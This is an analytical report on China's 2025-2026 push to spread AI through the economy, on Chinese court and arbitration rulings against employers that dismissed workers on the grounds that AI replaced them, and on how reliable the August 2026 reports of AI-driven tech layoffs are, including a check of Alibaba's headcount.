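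### The AI Plus opinion of August 2025

The State Council, China's cabinet, released *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* on 26 August 2025. The document is an "opinion", which sets a direction while ministries and provinces work out the details. It names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

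The opinion also calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not specify whether these are percentages of people, households, companies or something else. The devices include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and wearables, so the country could get much of the way to 70% just by replacing old phones with AI-equipped ones. The target should not be read as a plan for 70% of companies to adopt AI or for AI to take over 70% of jobs.

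In the opinion, the State Council lists software first among the service sectors where it wants agents in wide use, ahead of finance, law and logistics. It also calls on software companies to rebuild their own products and services around AI, and encourages companies in general to work AI into their "strategic planning, organizational structures, and business processes". A software company that reorganised its teams around coding agents in 2026 was therefore doing roughly what the government had recommended, whether or not the opinion influenced its decision.

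The State Council document covers jobs in one paragraph of three sentences. The State Council wanted AI to create new jobs and improve existing ones, and wanted AI agents used in posts that are dangerous or hard to fill. It promised support for training in AI skills. Officials were to use AI to assess employment risks, and to steer resources towards fields that create many jobs in order to soften the impact. So the drafters expected some job losses, but they did not require employers to warn, retrain or consult anyone.

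### What the five-year plan added in March 2026

China's legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day. The plan commits the government to implementing AI Plus in full and restates the six fields, according to the English translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. It again lists software and information services first among the services that should adopt agents.

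None of the plan's twenty headline indicators measures the use of AI. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. The target for labour productivity to grow faster than GDP matters more for jobs. Productivity here is GDP divided by the number of people in work, so it can grow faster than GDP only if that number falls. In 2025 GDP grew by 5% and productivity by 6.1%, which implies that about 1% fewer people were in work. Retirement could explain a fall of that size in an ageing country, and the plan also aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%. These targets are "anticipatory", meaning officials should work towards them but are not bound to meet them.

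The plan goes further on job losses than the opinion does. It promises a survey mechanism to track AI's effect on employment, along with retraining and help for workers who have to change jobs. The government would also assess how major policies and projects affect employment. The survey was still a promise in March 2026, which suggests that officials did not have good data on how AI was affecting jobs. The State Council followed up with employment guidelines in October.

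MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's pledge of "extraordinary measures". In EUCLERA's translation, the phrase is "unconventional measures" and appears in a passage about China making its own chips, machine tools, basic software and other technologies, which is a different aim from getting employers to use AI.

### How a national target reaches an employer

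National policy can affect a software company with 200 staff through subsidies, state-owned customers, local officials and the price of AI tools, even though the company has no 70% target of its own.

Some subsidies pay companies for projects they have already finished. Guangdong, a large manufacturing province, invited applications for one such fund in 广东省工业和信息化厅's *关于开展2026年省级制造业当家重点任务保障专项资金支持推动人工智能赋能新型工业化标杆项目入库的预通知* (2025). Manufacturers that had used AI in design, production, maintenance or supply chains could apply, as could the companies that built the tools. Applicants needed invoices and proof of payment for a project finished by 31 July 2025, and had to show measurable economic and social benefits. A factory could presumably count a lower wage bill as an economic benefit, but layoffs would hardly help it show social benefits.

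Computing vouchers pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025. The five-year plan encourages government purchases of computing services and promises lower computing costs for small and medium-sized companies, though it does not mention vouchers by name. Vouchers help most with training a model or running one on a large scale. They matter less to an employer that only wants a coding agent, since light use of a cheap Chinese model costs a few hundred dollars a year per programmer.

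The government has more direct influence over state-owned companies. The commission that supervises the central state-owned groups was one of eight government bodies that issued MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The eight bodies plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. IDC also reports a target of 1,000 high-quality industrial agents by 2027. In a 2025 notice, MIIT had already asked provinces and central state-owned groups to propose AI projects, normally up to 50 per province. Companies took part voluntarily. State-owned groups also face political pressure to hire graduates and avoid layoffs, so a push to use AI does not necessarily lead to job cuts there.

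Procurement probably affects software companies more, because many of them sell to state-owned groups and government offices. The State Council's opinion calls for government purchasing to support AI, and for wider use of AI in public administration. If a city seeks bids for an agent that handles permit applications, the bidders need people who can build agents and may need fewer who can build online forms. This effect is likely, but its size is hard to estimate.

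Local governments compete to meet national targets early. For example, Chongqing, a southwestern municipality of about 32 million people, aims for a penetration rate above 70% by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and above 80% by 2027. Its government set these targets in an AI Plus action plan sent to every district and municipal department in December 2025. The plan uses the national wording, so its percentages are just as ambiguous. In July 2026, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) added two targets: a rate above 90% by 2030, which matches the national target, and a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

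Other places set different kinds of targets. Shanghai's plan of August 2025, co-signed by the city's regulator of state-owned companies, aims for 3,000 manufacturers to apply AI within three years. Beijing aims to grow its AI industry to over 550 billion yuan in 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan*, 2026). The industry ministry valued the whole country's core AI industry at 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Beijing's target is 46% of that, so the city probably counts more kinds of business than the ministry does. Superiors judge local officials partly on such figures, so the officials have reason to press companies to adopt AI and to count generously.

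Many employers would have adopted AI without official prompting because open-weight models had become so cheap. The consultancy 亿欧智库 estimated in 2025 that the cost of running a model on a company's own equipment had fallen by 90%. The exact figure is doubtful, but the cost clearly fell. By June 2026 China was using more than 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes) a day, according to 每日经济新闻. That is over 350,000 per person, far more than people could read or type, so most of it must come from programs that call models automatically, including coding agents. The State Council supports open-source models, but DeepSeek released its cheap and widely copied R1 model in January 2025, seven months before the council's opinion.

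### How many companies use AI

Coverage of 2026 gives very different figures for AI use. The best known is IDC's, which Ma (2025) reports in the most detail in *AI powering China's industrial evolution*. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives the official figure and its definition. Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026) gives a much higher number, but it covers digital upgrades in general.

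| Share | Companies counted | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% in 2024, 47.5% in 2025 | Industrial enterprises (IDC) | Deploying large models and agents |
| More than 30% at the end of 2025 | Manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan (official) | Having adopted AI |
| More than 60%, no date given | Leading Chinese companies (IDC) | Starting to bring generative AI into core processes |
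| 89.6% in December 2025 | Major industrial firms (a state research academy) | Digital upgrading, with or without AI |

The first two rows look inconsistent because every company that uses a large model uses AI, so IDC's 47.5% should be lower than the official share. IDC's figure is also older, since Ma's article appeared on 18 August 2025 and the official figure describes the end of that year. The two counts must differ in which companies they cover or in how much use counts. IDC may have surveyed mostly larger companies with technology budgets, and it may have counted companies that had tried a model only once. The official threshold of 20 million yuan is only about $3 million, so the official figure includes many fairly ordinary factories. "More than 30%" could also mean 31% or 39%. Ma does not describe IDC's sample, so it is impossible to tell how much each of these matters.

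The fivefold rise in a year that IDC reports is possible, given how cheap models became in early 2025, but it could also come from a change in the sample or the question. Ma adds that the share of companies using AI in several areas of their business rose from 1.7% to 35%. If both numbers are shares of all industrial enterprises, about three-quarters of the companies using AI in 2025 used it in several areas, compared with fewer than one in five the year before.

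Press reports sometimes drop the official definitions. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, gave the 30% figure to the press on 5 March 2026. Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026) applies it to large manufacturers, while CGTN's *MIIT minister* (2026) applies it to manufacturing firms in general, which would include many small workshops the official count leaves out.

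The jump IDC reported also came too early to result from the AI Plus opinion, which appeared eight days after Ma's article. Earlier policies may have helped, since the government had used the "AI Plus" slogan since March 2024. The industrial figures cover factories, so they are weak evidence about programmers' employers. The "AI + software" plan of September 2026 sets a target of spreading coding tools to 20,000 larger software companies by 2028, but that doesn't show how many companies use them.

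### Why the government wants speed

The government's main argument for AI is that it raises productivity. Wang and Liu reported in the *People's Daily* that the industry ministry presented results from 15 "leading factories" at a press conference in January 2026. On average, production efficiency had risen by 29% and the share of defective products had fallen by 47%. If efficiency here means output per hour of work, these factories could make the same amount with 22% fewer hours. But the ministry chose them as models for others, so an ordinary factory would probably gain less. They had also rebuilt production lines and installed new equipment, so AI accounts for only part of the gain.

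The second argument is that China is running short of workers. The population aged 16 to 59 fell by nearly 7 million in 2024. The five-year plan describes demographic change as a challenge to the economy and calls for AI-driven robots in sectors with labour shortages or dangerous work. This is a good reason to automate a foundry or a warehouse night shift, but it fits software poorly, because job-seekers there already outnumbered vacancies in 2024 and the age-35 threshold pushes experienced people out. China is also gradually raising the retirement age, so a programmer who loses a job at 40 may have to wait more than twenty years for a pension.

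Rivalry with the United States is another factor. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that this is China's first five-year plan since Washington and its partners restricted exports of advanced chips. The restrictions make it harder for Chinese companies to train the largest models but are less of an obstacle to using good models in more places, and the plan refers to seizing "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

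Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks this state support may bring AI into more fields sooner than in other countries. In the Associated Press' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026), another edition of its story about Fei Zhaojun, she says that the government "is really into diffusing AI across the economy". Testing her claim would require surveys that ask companies in several countries the same question. Her claim seems most plausible for hospitals, government offices and state-owned factories, which might otherwise move slowly. State support probably matters least in software. Programmers in America took up coding agents without a national plan, to the point where many refused to join METR's experiment because they might have to work without AI.

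### The risk to consumer spending

The Associated Press reports that some economists think fast AI adoption could eventually weaken the Chinese economy, because people who lose their jobs, or fear losing them, spend less.

Fear of layoffs could reduce spending more than the layoffs themselves. Suppose 100 programmers each spend 100,000 yuan a year. If five lose their jobs and cut their spending by 40%, total spending falls by 200,000 yuan. If the other 95 get nervous and cut theirs by just 5%, it falls by another 475,000 yuan. Many programmers have large mortgages and already expect a short career, so they have good reason to be careful with money.

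An individual employer has no incentive to consider how its layoffs reduce consumer spending, because it keeps all the wages it saves while shops, restaurants and car makers across the country share the lost sales. If many employers cut jobs, they can all end up with fewer customers, including some who buy software. Faster coding leaves a whole team with enough work only if demand for its software grows, which is less likely when households are cutting back.

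There are good replies to this argument. The money employers save can go into lower prices, higher pay for the remaining staff, or new businesses that hire. The five-year plan includes a goal of raising wages in line with productivity, which would solve much of the problem if it were met. Software's 8 million employees are also only about 1% of China's workforce, so the effect would have to spread to many other occupations before it showed up in national spending.

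Demand was also weak before coding agents arrived, largely because of the property slump that began in 2021. According to the plan itself, "effective demand is sluggish" and employment and incomes are under considerable pressure. The weak spending of 2026 should therefore not be blamed on AI. It is reasonable to worry, though, that China is adding a new source of insecurity when households are already reluctant to spend, and that the government's push for speed leaves them less time to adjust.

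### From the policy to a particular layoff

The policy documents show that the government wants companies to use AI and supports them in doing so, but not that it caused any particular company to dismiss anyone. The Associated Press reports that Fei's boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders, and that Fei lost his job two weeks later. This is some evidence that AI played a part in the decision, but it isn't evidence of a subsidy, a target or a call from an official. A company with rising costs could have made the same decision without any of these.

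Better evidence could come from a subsidy application that listed the posts a project had made unnecessary, or from the minutes of a state-owned company that tied a staff cut to an AI target. Researchers could also compare cities. Chongqing set an earlier deadline than the national one, so if official targets drive layoffs, programmers there should have fared worse in 2026 than programmers in similar cities with later deadlines. However, an ambitious city may also attract AI companies that hire programmers, which could hide job losses at other employers there.

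## Dismissals blamed on AI in arbitration and court, 2025 to 2026

China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, allows employers to dismiss workers only on the grounds it lists. Replacement by AI is not one of them, so companies have tried to justify such dismissals under a listed ground, usually a "major change in objective circumstances". Between December 2025 and November 2026, authorities in Beijing, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Yantai each published a case in which the company had tried this and lost.

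### The lawful ways to end a contract

Severance depends on N, one month's pay for each year of service. For a programmer who has worked five years and earns 25,000 yuan a month, N is 125,000 yuan. The table shows what the employer would owe in the most relevant situations, before any legal cap.

| How the contract ends | Main conditions | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement proposed by the employer | The worker signs | N, 125,000 yuan, unless they settle on another sum |
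| Serious misconduct | Proof of the misconduct | Nothing |
| Incompetence | The worker still can't do the job after training or a transfer | N+1, 150,000 yuan |
| Major change in objective circumstances | The contract has become impossible to perform, and talks on changing it have failed | N+1, 150,000 yuan |
| Mass layoff | A listed business reason and a set procedure | N, 125,000 yuan |
| Expiry of a fixed-term contract | The employer doesn't renew, or offers worse terms | N, 125,000 yuan |
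| Unlawful dismissal | None of the lawful grounds applies | 2N, 250,000 yuan, or the job back |

The "+1" is a month's pay in place of 30 days' written notice. For anyone who earns more than three times the local average wage, N is based on three times that average instead of actual pay and counts at most twelve years of service. In a city where the average is 10,000 yuan a month, a programmer earning 40,000 a month with five years' service would get an N of 150,000 yuan instead of 200,000.

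An employer who pays N+1 and then loses in court owes another N−1 months' pay to bring the total to 2N. In the example this is 100,000 yuan, or four months' salary. After one year's service it is zero, because N+1 and 2N both equal two months' pay. The penalty therefore gives little protection to recent graduates, whose routine coding is the easiest work to hand to an AI agent.

A company must follow the mass-layoff procedure when it cuts at least 20 people, or at least 10% of its staff. It must explain the situation to the union or to all employees 30 days in advance, listen to their views and report its plan to the local labour authority. The law doesn't require the authority's approval, although 斯凯, a commentator on the business site Huxiu, describes a strict approval requirement in *AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* (2026). Fei Zhaojun's employer, which let about 160 people go, would have had to follow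 the procedure unless it ended the contracts in some other way, such as by agreement.

The law explicitly lists "major technological innovation" as a reason for a mass layoff, if the company still needs fewer people after it has tried changing their contracts. Oddly, this means a company that wants to dismiss 20 programmers because of coding agents can at least argue this ground, while a company of 200 that wants to dismiss one programmer can't. The disputes in the four published cases were about "major change" instead, so they don't settle whether a coding agent counts as a major technological innovation.

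### Zhou's case in Hangzhou

In November 2022, a man surnamed Zhou became a quality supervisor at a Hangzhou technology company, earning 25,000 yuan a month. He matched users' questions with language models and filtered out content that was illegal or violated privacy, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the fullest English account of the file the court released.

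In January 2025, when Zhou was 35, the company proposed moving him to an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan a month. *Zhejiang Daily* (浙江日报) reported in *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (2026) that he had a mortgage, ageing parents and a son who had just started kindergarten. He refused the move, and the company dismissed him.

中国新闻周刊 reports that the company cited the impact of AI as its reason for dismissing Zhou, while EHangzhou mentions restructuring and reduced staffing needs. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, Zhou learned only during arbitration that the company thought AI could do his work, which probably explains the difference. His lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told 中国新闻周刊 that many employers leave AI out of the dismissal letter and bring it up later to present the dismissal as the result of objective business conditions.

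Labour disputes in China go to an arbitration panel before they can go to court. The panel ruled in Zhou's favour. The company sued in a district court in August 2025, lost, and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which also ruled against it. The court published the case on 28 April 2026, about fifteen months after the dismissal.

Most reports give the award as "more than 260,000 yuan", and 新闻日日睇's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026) gives the exact figure, 261,695 yuan. This seems too high for a man who had held his post for just over two years, since 2N would be about 125,000 yuan. It also seems strange that the award was lower than the 311,695 yuan the company had already offered him.

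The two sums differ by exactly 50,000 yuan, or two months of Zhou's pay, as they would if the company had paid him N+1 and the award raised the total to 2N. N would then be 286,695 yuan, or about eleven and a half years' service. *Zhejiang Daily* reports that Zhou had moved to the company, a new subsidiary, from a job at a financial firm, and earlier service normally counts when an employer arranges such a move. If this reading is right, the dismissal cost the company about 573,000 yuan, and the lawsuit concerned only the last 262,000.

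The appeal court gave three reasons for its decision. Bringing in AI was not a "major change", a term that usually refers to events such as a relocation or a merger. The company had not shown that Zhou's contract was impossible to perform. And a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. The court added that the company's grounds "did not fall under negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties", as translated in Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). The presiding judge, Shi Guoqiang, concluded that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper.

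Choosing a cheaper way to work did not release the company from a contract it could still carry out, so the court did not need to find that AI was incapable of doing Zhou's job. Jiang considers the size of the pay cut central to the court's view of the transfer. A better offer would have helped the company on that point, but on the court's reasoning the company would still have lost on the other two.

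### The map-data case in Beijing

An arbitration panel in Beijing had earlier reached a similar result. Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since July 2009, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In early 2024 the company switched to automated, AI-led collection and abolished Liu's department. It dismissed Liu at the end of that year, citing a major change in objective circumstances. Beijing's labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten typical arbitration cases of the year.

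The panel used a definition that Beijing's high court and arbitration commission had adopted for such disputes, which Huanqiu (环球网) sets out in *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025). The change must be one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract. It must also make all or most of the contract impossible to carry out, or so expensive that carrying it out would be plainly unfair. Natural disasters qualify, as do relocations and shutdowns forced by a change in law or policy. The panel decided that the company had chosen to adopt AI to compete, so it could not pass the ordinary risks of new technology on to Liu.

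The phrase about expense gives employers some room to argue. A company might say that it could no longer afford to pay people to drive around collecting data once competitors had automated the work. But it would have to show that keeping the worker was unfairly expensive, and showing that the worker costs more than software is probably not enough.

### Later rulings in Guangzhou and Yantai

In the Guangzhou case, an employer said AI could do the work of a graphic designer, Wei, and abolished the post after a little over three years. The company paid about 41,000 yuan, covering severance and a month's pay in place of notice. Wei asked for the 2N rate, but the arbitrators sided with the company, according to *China Youth Daily* (中国青年报) in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026). A district court reversed this and awarded Wei about 35,000 yuan more, and the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld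 the award.

The employer won in arbitration, but the courts disagreed, mainly for two reasons. The company still needed design skills, since it had created a new post for designers who could handle whole projects, and it had given Wei no training in working with AI. The company said it had offered Wei the new post orally but produced no evidence of this. Wei said an offer would have been welcome.

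Chen Shiyuan, a judge at the appeal court, explained the test in *Southern Metropolis Daily* (南方都市报)'s *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！* (2026). In her view, whether replacement by AI is a major change depends on the particular industry and post. A court has to ask whether the replacement was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The function of the post must also have disappeared permanently, with no reasonable way to keep the worker on through training or a transfer. An employer could in theory meet this test, but a software company seems unlikely to.

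In November 2026 the intermediate court in Yantai, Shandong province, published the case of Kang, a cashier who had joined a company in August 2015. The company abolished Kang's post in 2024, saying that its finance system had become more intelligent. *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), from the local news site Shuimu (水母网), reports that the company's contracts and board resolutions showed that it had decided to reorganise, but not that the new system had made Kang's post unnecessary. Before the talks began, the company had already judged Kang unsuited to any vacant post, and during them it said that it would not pursue a transfer. The company's own union objected in writing. Kang received 78,000 yuan on top of the severance already paid.

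The Yantai court examined whether the evidence linked the software to the lost job, a question that played little part in the Hangzhou case. It did not reject the employer's argument about technology outright. An employer with proper records of what the system did, and of honest talks about other positions, would have had a better chance there than Kang's employer did.

### A weakness in the courts' reasoning

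The argument that adopting AI is a voluntary business choice appears in all these decisions, but it can't explain them on its own. Companies also choose to merge, and usually choose to relocate, yet Chen's explanation and the Hangzhou ruling both treat such events as typical major changes. Beijing's definition is more consistent because it covers only relocations that follow from a change in law or policy.

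A better explanation is that adopting AI rarely makes it impossible to keep a worker on. An employee may have no workplace to go to after a factory moves 500 kilometres, but a company that buys a coding agent still has a workplace for its programmers and still needs someone to write requirements and review code. None of the four workers was a programmer, but this reasoning fits programmers fairly well.

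Employers will also find it harder to argue that AI was unforeseeable. When Liu took the job in 2009, almost nobody expected software to take over the work. By 2025, programmers were already using coding assistants daily, so a company that hired one that year could hardly claim it didn't expect the tools to improve.

Yin Feiyang, a doctoral student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that the current rule suits these disputes poorly and should change. According to *China Youth Daily*, Yin wants employers to have an explicit duty to resettle workers whom AI replaces, and thinks training would help more than negotiating a different post. Hong Guibin, a labour lawyer in Shanghai, does not think the law has a gap. He thinks courts can apply the existing rules to new technology by looking at the company's business, its efforts to place the worker and whether the original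 work really had to disappear.

### What workers find hard to prove

Jiang told 中国新闻周刊 that workers struggle to prove that the claimed replacement by AI really happened and was not an excuse for cutting costs. Jiang said they also struggle to prove that the company used AI as a pretext to demote them and cut their pay until they left.

In Chinese labour disputes, the employer normally has to justify a dismissal. That rule helped Wei and Kang, whose employers lost partly for lack of evidence, but it helps much less when there is no formal dismissal. Someone who resigns after a 40% pay cut has to show that the company forced the change, and the company's computers hold the records of who decided what and what the AI system could do. Chen advises workers to keep evidence of any restructuring, the abolition of their post and the talks. Jiang would like companies to put their AI plans and transfer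 offers in writing beforehand, as part of the proposed "unemployment buffer period".

A worker's victory is therefore little help in telling real replacement by AI from AI-washing. Zhou could win even if a model did his whole job, and Kang won partly because the company hadn't shown that the system had replaced anyone.

### Why this is not a ban on replacing workers

Press coverage often made the decisions sound broader than they were. *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal* (Zhang, 2025) suggests a general rule in its headline. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) is more accurate, because "simply" allows for other lawful grounds for dismissal, but it describes the rulings as a significant precedent.

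Under these decisions, an employer cannot end a contract early and pay only N+1 just because it has adopted AI. It can still install the AI system and move work to it. The Hangzhou court wrote that "labour law allows employers to undertake technological changes and upgrade their operations", but insisted that they respect workers' rights, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). Zhou asked for more money and got it, but he did not return to his job. A company that saves a full salary may still find it worthwhile to pay the extra four months' wages.

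"Precedent" is also misleading, because one Chinese court's decision does not bind another. The Supreme People's Court publishes "guiding cases", which lower courts are supposed to follow in similar disputes. A typical case from an intermediate court or a labour bureau has less weight. District courts in Hangzhou will probably follow Zhou's case, since the court that decided it also hears their appeals, but a judge in Chengdu may decide differently. The agreement between four cities still gives employers a fairly strong hint of what to expect.

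The published cases are a poor guide to how often workers win. Courts and bureaus pick typical cases to send a message, and an employer's victory would be an awkward choice in the week before International Workers' Day. Few disputes over replacement by AI are known. *Zhejiang Daily* found 12 in the national database of judgments, which leaves out settlements and many rulings. Hangzhou alone handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, about 62% more than the year before, according to figures from the city's intermediate court reported by *Sixth Tone*. AI can't account for much of that rise if so few cases mention it.

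### The departures that never reach a court

The rulings concern people whom a company dismissed against their will and who then fought the dismissal. Many departures don't fit that description.

A company can offer a worker money to sign an agreement to leave. In the example of five years' service, it might offer 175,000 yuan at once, while the worker might win 250,000 yuan in a dispute that could last more than a year. Many people with a mortgage would sign. Courts generally uphold such agreements unless the worker can show fraud, coercion or obvious unfairness, so once the worker has signed, it hardly matters whether AI was the reason.

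An even simpler option for employers is to let a contract expire. When a programmer's first three-year contract ends, the employer can decline to renew it without giving a reason, but must pay three months' severance. The employer usually cannot do this when a second contract ends, because the worker can then insist on a permanent one.

Outsourced programmers may work for years in a large internet company's offices, but their contracts are with a supplier. If the internet company buys coding agents and cancels its order with the supplier, it does not dismiss anyone itself. The supplier must then find the programmers other work or end their contracts. If it ends them, it can cite the loss of a customer, which looks more like an outside event than its own decision to use AI would. None of the four published cases involved this situation.

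斯凯 argues that companies are turning to these quieter methods because of legal risk. He says technology and entertainment companies began cutting outsourced staff and freezing graduate recruitment in March 2026. When someone leaves, a manager may have the team use AI to cover the work for three months before deciding whether to hire. This is a commentator's description, not a survey, and companies with slow profit growth had reasons to freeze hiring anyway. But the legal incentive is real, because a graduate who would have got the job has no contract or employer to sue, and probably doesn't know the vacancy existed.

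## The layoff reports of August 2026 and their figures

News stories often omit the employer's reasons for a dismissal, which a court file contains. The stories that made China's AI layoffs known abroad in August 2026 have different weaknesses. The Associated Press interviewed a programmer who had lost his job but reported almost nothing about his employer. IANS repeated large figures from the Sri Lankan *Daily Mirror* without explaining where the newspaper got them.

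### Fei Zhaojun's layoff

Fei, 40, worked as a programmer in Beijing. His boss asked him whether AI could soon replace humans in coding jobs, and two weeks later he and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs. The American magazine *Fortune* republished the Associated Press story on 24 August with the boss's question in the headline.

Until recently, Fei doubted that AI could program perfectly, though his bosses thought it was close enough. He now thinks mid-level coders' jobs are "essentially replaceable in most of the cases" and that people have to use AI because everyone else does. He told the Associated Press that he was taking a career break and making short videos about ordinary people's lives, though the videos don't earn him a living.

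The story doesn't name the employer or give the date of the layoff, the number of programmers among the 160 or the company's stated reason. The Associated Press dates photographs of Fei at home to 13 July 2026, which shows only that he lost his job before then. The date matters because coding agents improved so quickly that an employer could hand them much more work in June 2026 than a year earlier.

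The mix of jobs cut matters even more. If 150 of the 160 were programmers and the company kept its products, AI would be a natural explanation. If the company closed a whole product line and also laid off its salespeople, testers and support staff, the programmers would probably have lost their jobs with or without coding agents.

The layoff process had probably begun before Fei's boss asked his question, two weeks before the layoff. If the company followed the mass-layoff procedure, which requires 30 days' notice, the process was already under way by then. Even if it used individual agreements instead, two weeks would be a short time to choose 160 people and work out their severance. The boss may have been trying to find out how many programmers the company could do without, in which case AI could have affected the size of the cut. He may also have been looking for a way to justify a layoff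 he already knew about.

Fei was also five years past the age-35 threshold, so a company cutting costs for any reason might have chosen him. AI probably played some part, because his bosses already believed that it could nearly do the work. It is impossible to tell from his account whether they would have kept him without it.

### How the claim grew firmer

The Associated Press calls Fei's experience "an increasingly common scenario" but gives no count of similar cases. It also reports that Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, "partly due to AI". This wording is fairly careful, but the report doesn't name the companies.

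The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, dropped much of that caution in its AI incident database. According to the entry, *AI Adoption in China Leads to Widespread Job Losses and Worker Anxiety* (2026), Fei and "over 160 colleagues" lost their jobs "as AI replaces human roles". The original number was about 160, and nobody had reported the employer's reason. The entry classes the layoffs as an "AI incident" on the grounds that the use of AI led directly to harm.

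The text on the page is a machine summary of the news story and adds no evidence to it. The page has a label saying the text is AI-generated and a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but someone who finds it through a search engine could still easily mistake it for a finding by OECD economists.

### The *Daily Mirror*'s numbers

IANS ran at least three stories in the summer of 2026 that relied on the *Daily Mirror*. It doesn't give the newspaper articles' titles or name their authors, so readers can't trace the figures to a company filing, a survey or an interview. The figures also changed between July and August.

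| Subject | IANS, 9 July | IANS, 8 August |
|---|---|---|
| Five internet companies | Nearly 130,000 jobs cut "over the past year" in the opening, more than 130,000 in 18 months further down | More than 130,000 in 18 months |
| Alibaba | From about 194,000 employees to 128,000, a fall of around 34% | Reduced its workforce by 30–40% |
| Baidu | Cut nearly 10,000 | Laid off thousands |
| JD.com | Planning about 12,000 cuts | Laid off thousands |

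The July version lists the five companies as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Baidu. It doesn't include JD.com, a large online retailer. It describes the cuts as planned and gives two headcounts for Alibaba. Reports a month later described the cuts as completed and gave only a vague percentage for Alibaba. IANS is more careful in its 17 August story, where it leaves out the total of 130,000 and writes that AI is "potentially reducing demand" for some skilled roles. It mentions a 45-year-old whom Alibaba dismissed after 22 years, but doesn't say whether AI was a factor.

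The total was already circulating by 6 July, the date of the OECD's *Mass Layoffs in China's Tech Sector Due to AI Adoption* (2026). This entry, also AI-generated, puts the cuts at around 130,000 and attributes them "primarily" to AI and automation, whereas IANS mentioned corporate restructuring as well as AI.

In October, *China's youth unemployment crisis structural transformation driven by AI adoption, govt inaction* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, relayed a similar story from the Nepalese outlet Hamrakura. The story lists JD.com instead of Baidu among the companies with mass layoffs. It gives the number of programmers in China as "between 7-9.4 million", apparently by combining the doubtful figure of seven million engineers with the ministry's broad count of developers. Because these stories mostly repeat one another, their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

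### Alibaba's missing 66,000 employees

Alibaba's fall from 194,000 employees to 128,000 is the easiest claim to check, because the company publishes its headcount every quarter. Both numbers match the totals for December 2024 and December 2025 listed in Stock Analysis' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (HKG:9988)* (2026), a page on a financial data site.

| End of | Employees | Change from the quarter before |
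|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 194,320 | |
| March 2025 | 124,320 | −70,000 |
| June 2025 | 123,711 | −609 |
| September 2025 | 126,661 | +2,950 |
| December 2025 | 128,197 | +1,536 |
| March 2026 | 131,462 | +3,265 |
| June 2026 | 132,165 | +703 |

The entire fall in headcount came in the first quarter of 2025. In its results for that quarter, Alibaba attributed the fall "mainly" to the sale of its subsidiary Sun Art, partly offset by new hires. Sun Art runs hypermarkets, so most of its employees work in shops. When Alibaba sold the chain in February 2025, they stopped counting as Alibaba employees but kept working for Sun Art under its new owner. Alibaba was also selling Intime, a department store chain, around the same time, but didn't mention this in explaining the fall.

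"Mainly" allows for some layoffs in that quarter. But Alibaba could hardly have replaced a third of its workforce with coding agents between January and March 2025, when those tools were only beginning to spread. Stock Analysis lists a one-year change of −34.03% beside the December 2025 figure without mentioning the sale, so a reader could easily mistake the drop for mass layoffs.

Alibaba has grown since the sale, with 7,845 more employees (about 6%) in June 2026 than in March 2025. The 18 months in the *Daily Mirror*'s report run from roughly January 2025 to June 2026, so Alibaba was adding staff for most of that time.

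The increase doesn't rule out layoffs among programmers. A company can dismiss 3,000 web developers, hire 4,000 AI engineers and shop workers, and report a net gain of 1,000. But Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gives some reason to doubt a large cut in technical staff. Spending on product development rose by half from a year earlier, to 22.5 billion yuan, and Alibaba attributes the rise to technology infrastructure and research and development personnel. Higher personnel spending could mean higher pay instead of more people, though, and Alibaba doesn't give the split.

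These results also contradict the claim in IANS's July story that companies are now cutting staff while profits grow. Alibaba's operating profit rose 24% in the financial year to March 2025, the year it sold Sun Art. In the June quarter of 2026, operating profit fell 57% from a year earlier, partly because of a European fine and a write-down, and headcount rose slightly.

The cost of AI could still threaten jobs at Alibaba. The company's capital expenditure reached 67.7 billion yuan in that quarter, which it attributes largely to AI infrastructure. That is about 512,000 yuan per employee, or nearly three years' pay for an average programmer. Spending on this scale gives Alibaba a reason to save on wages even in departments where AI has not taken over any work, though its total headcount shows no sign of such savings so far.

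### Headcounts at the other companies

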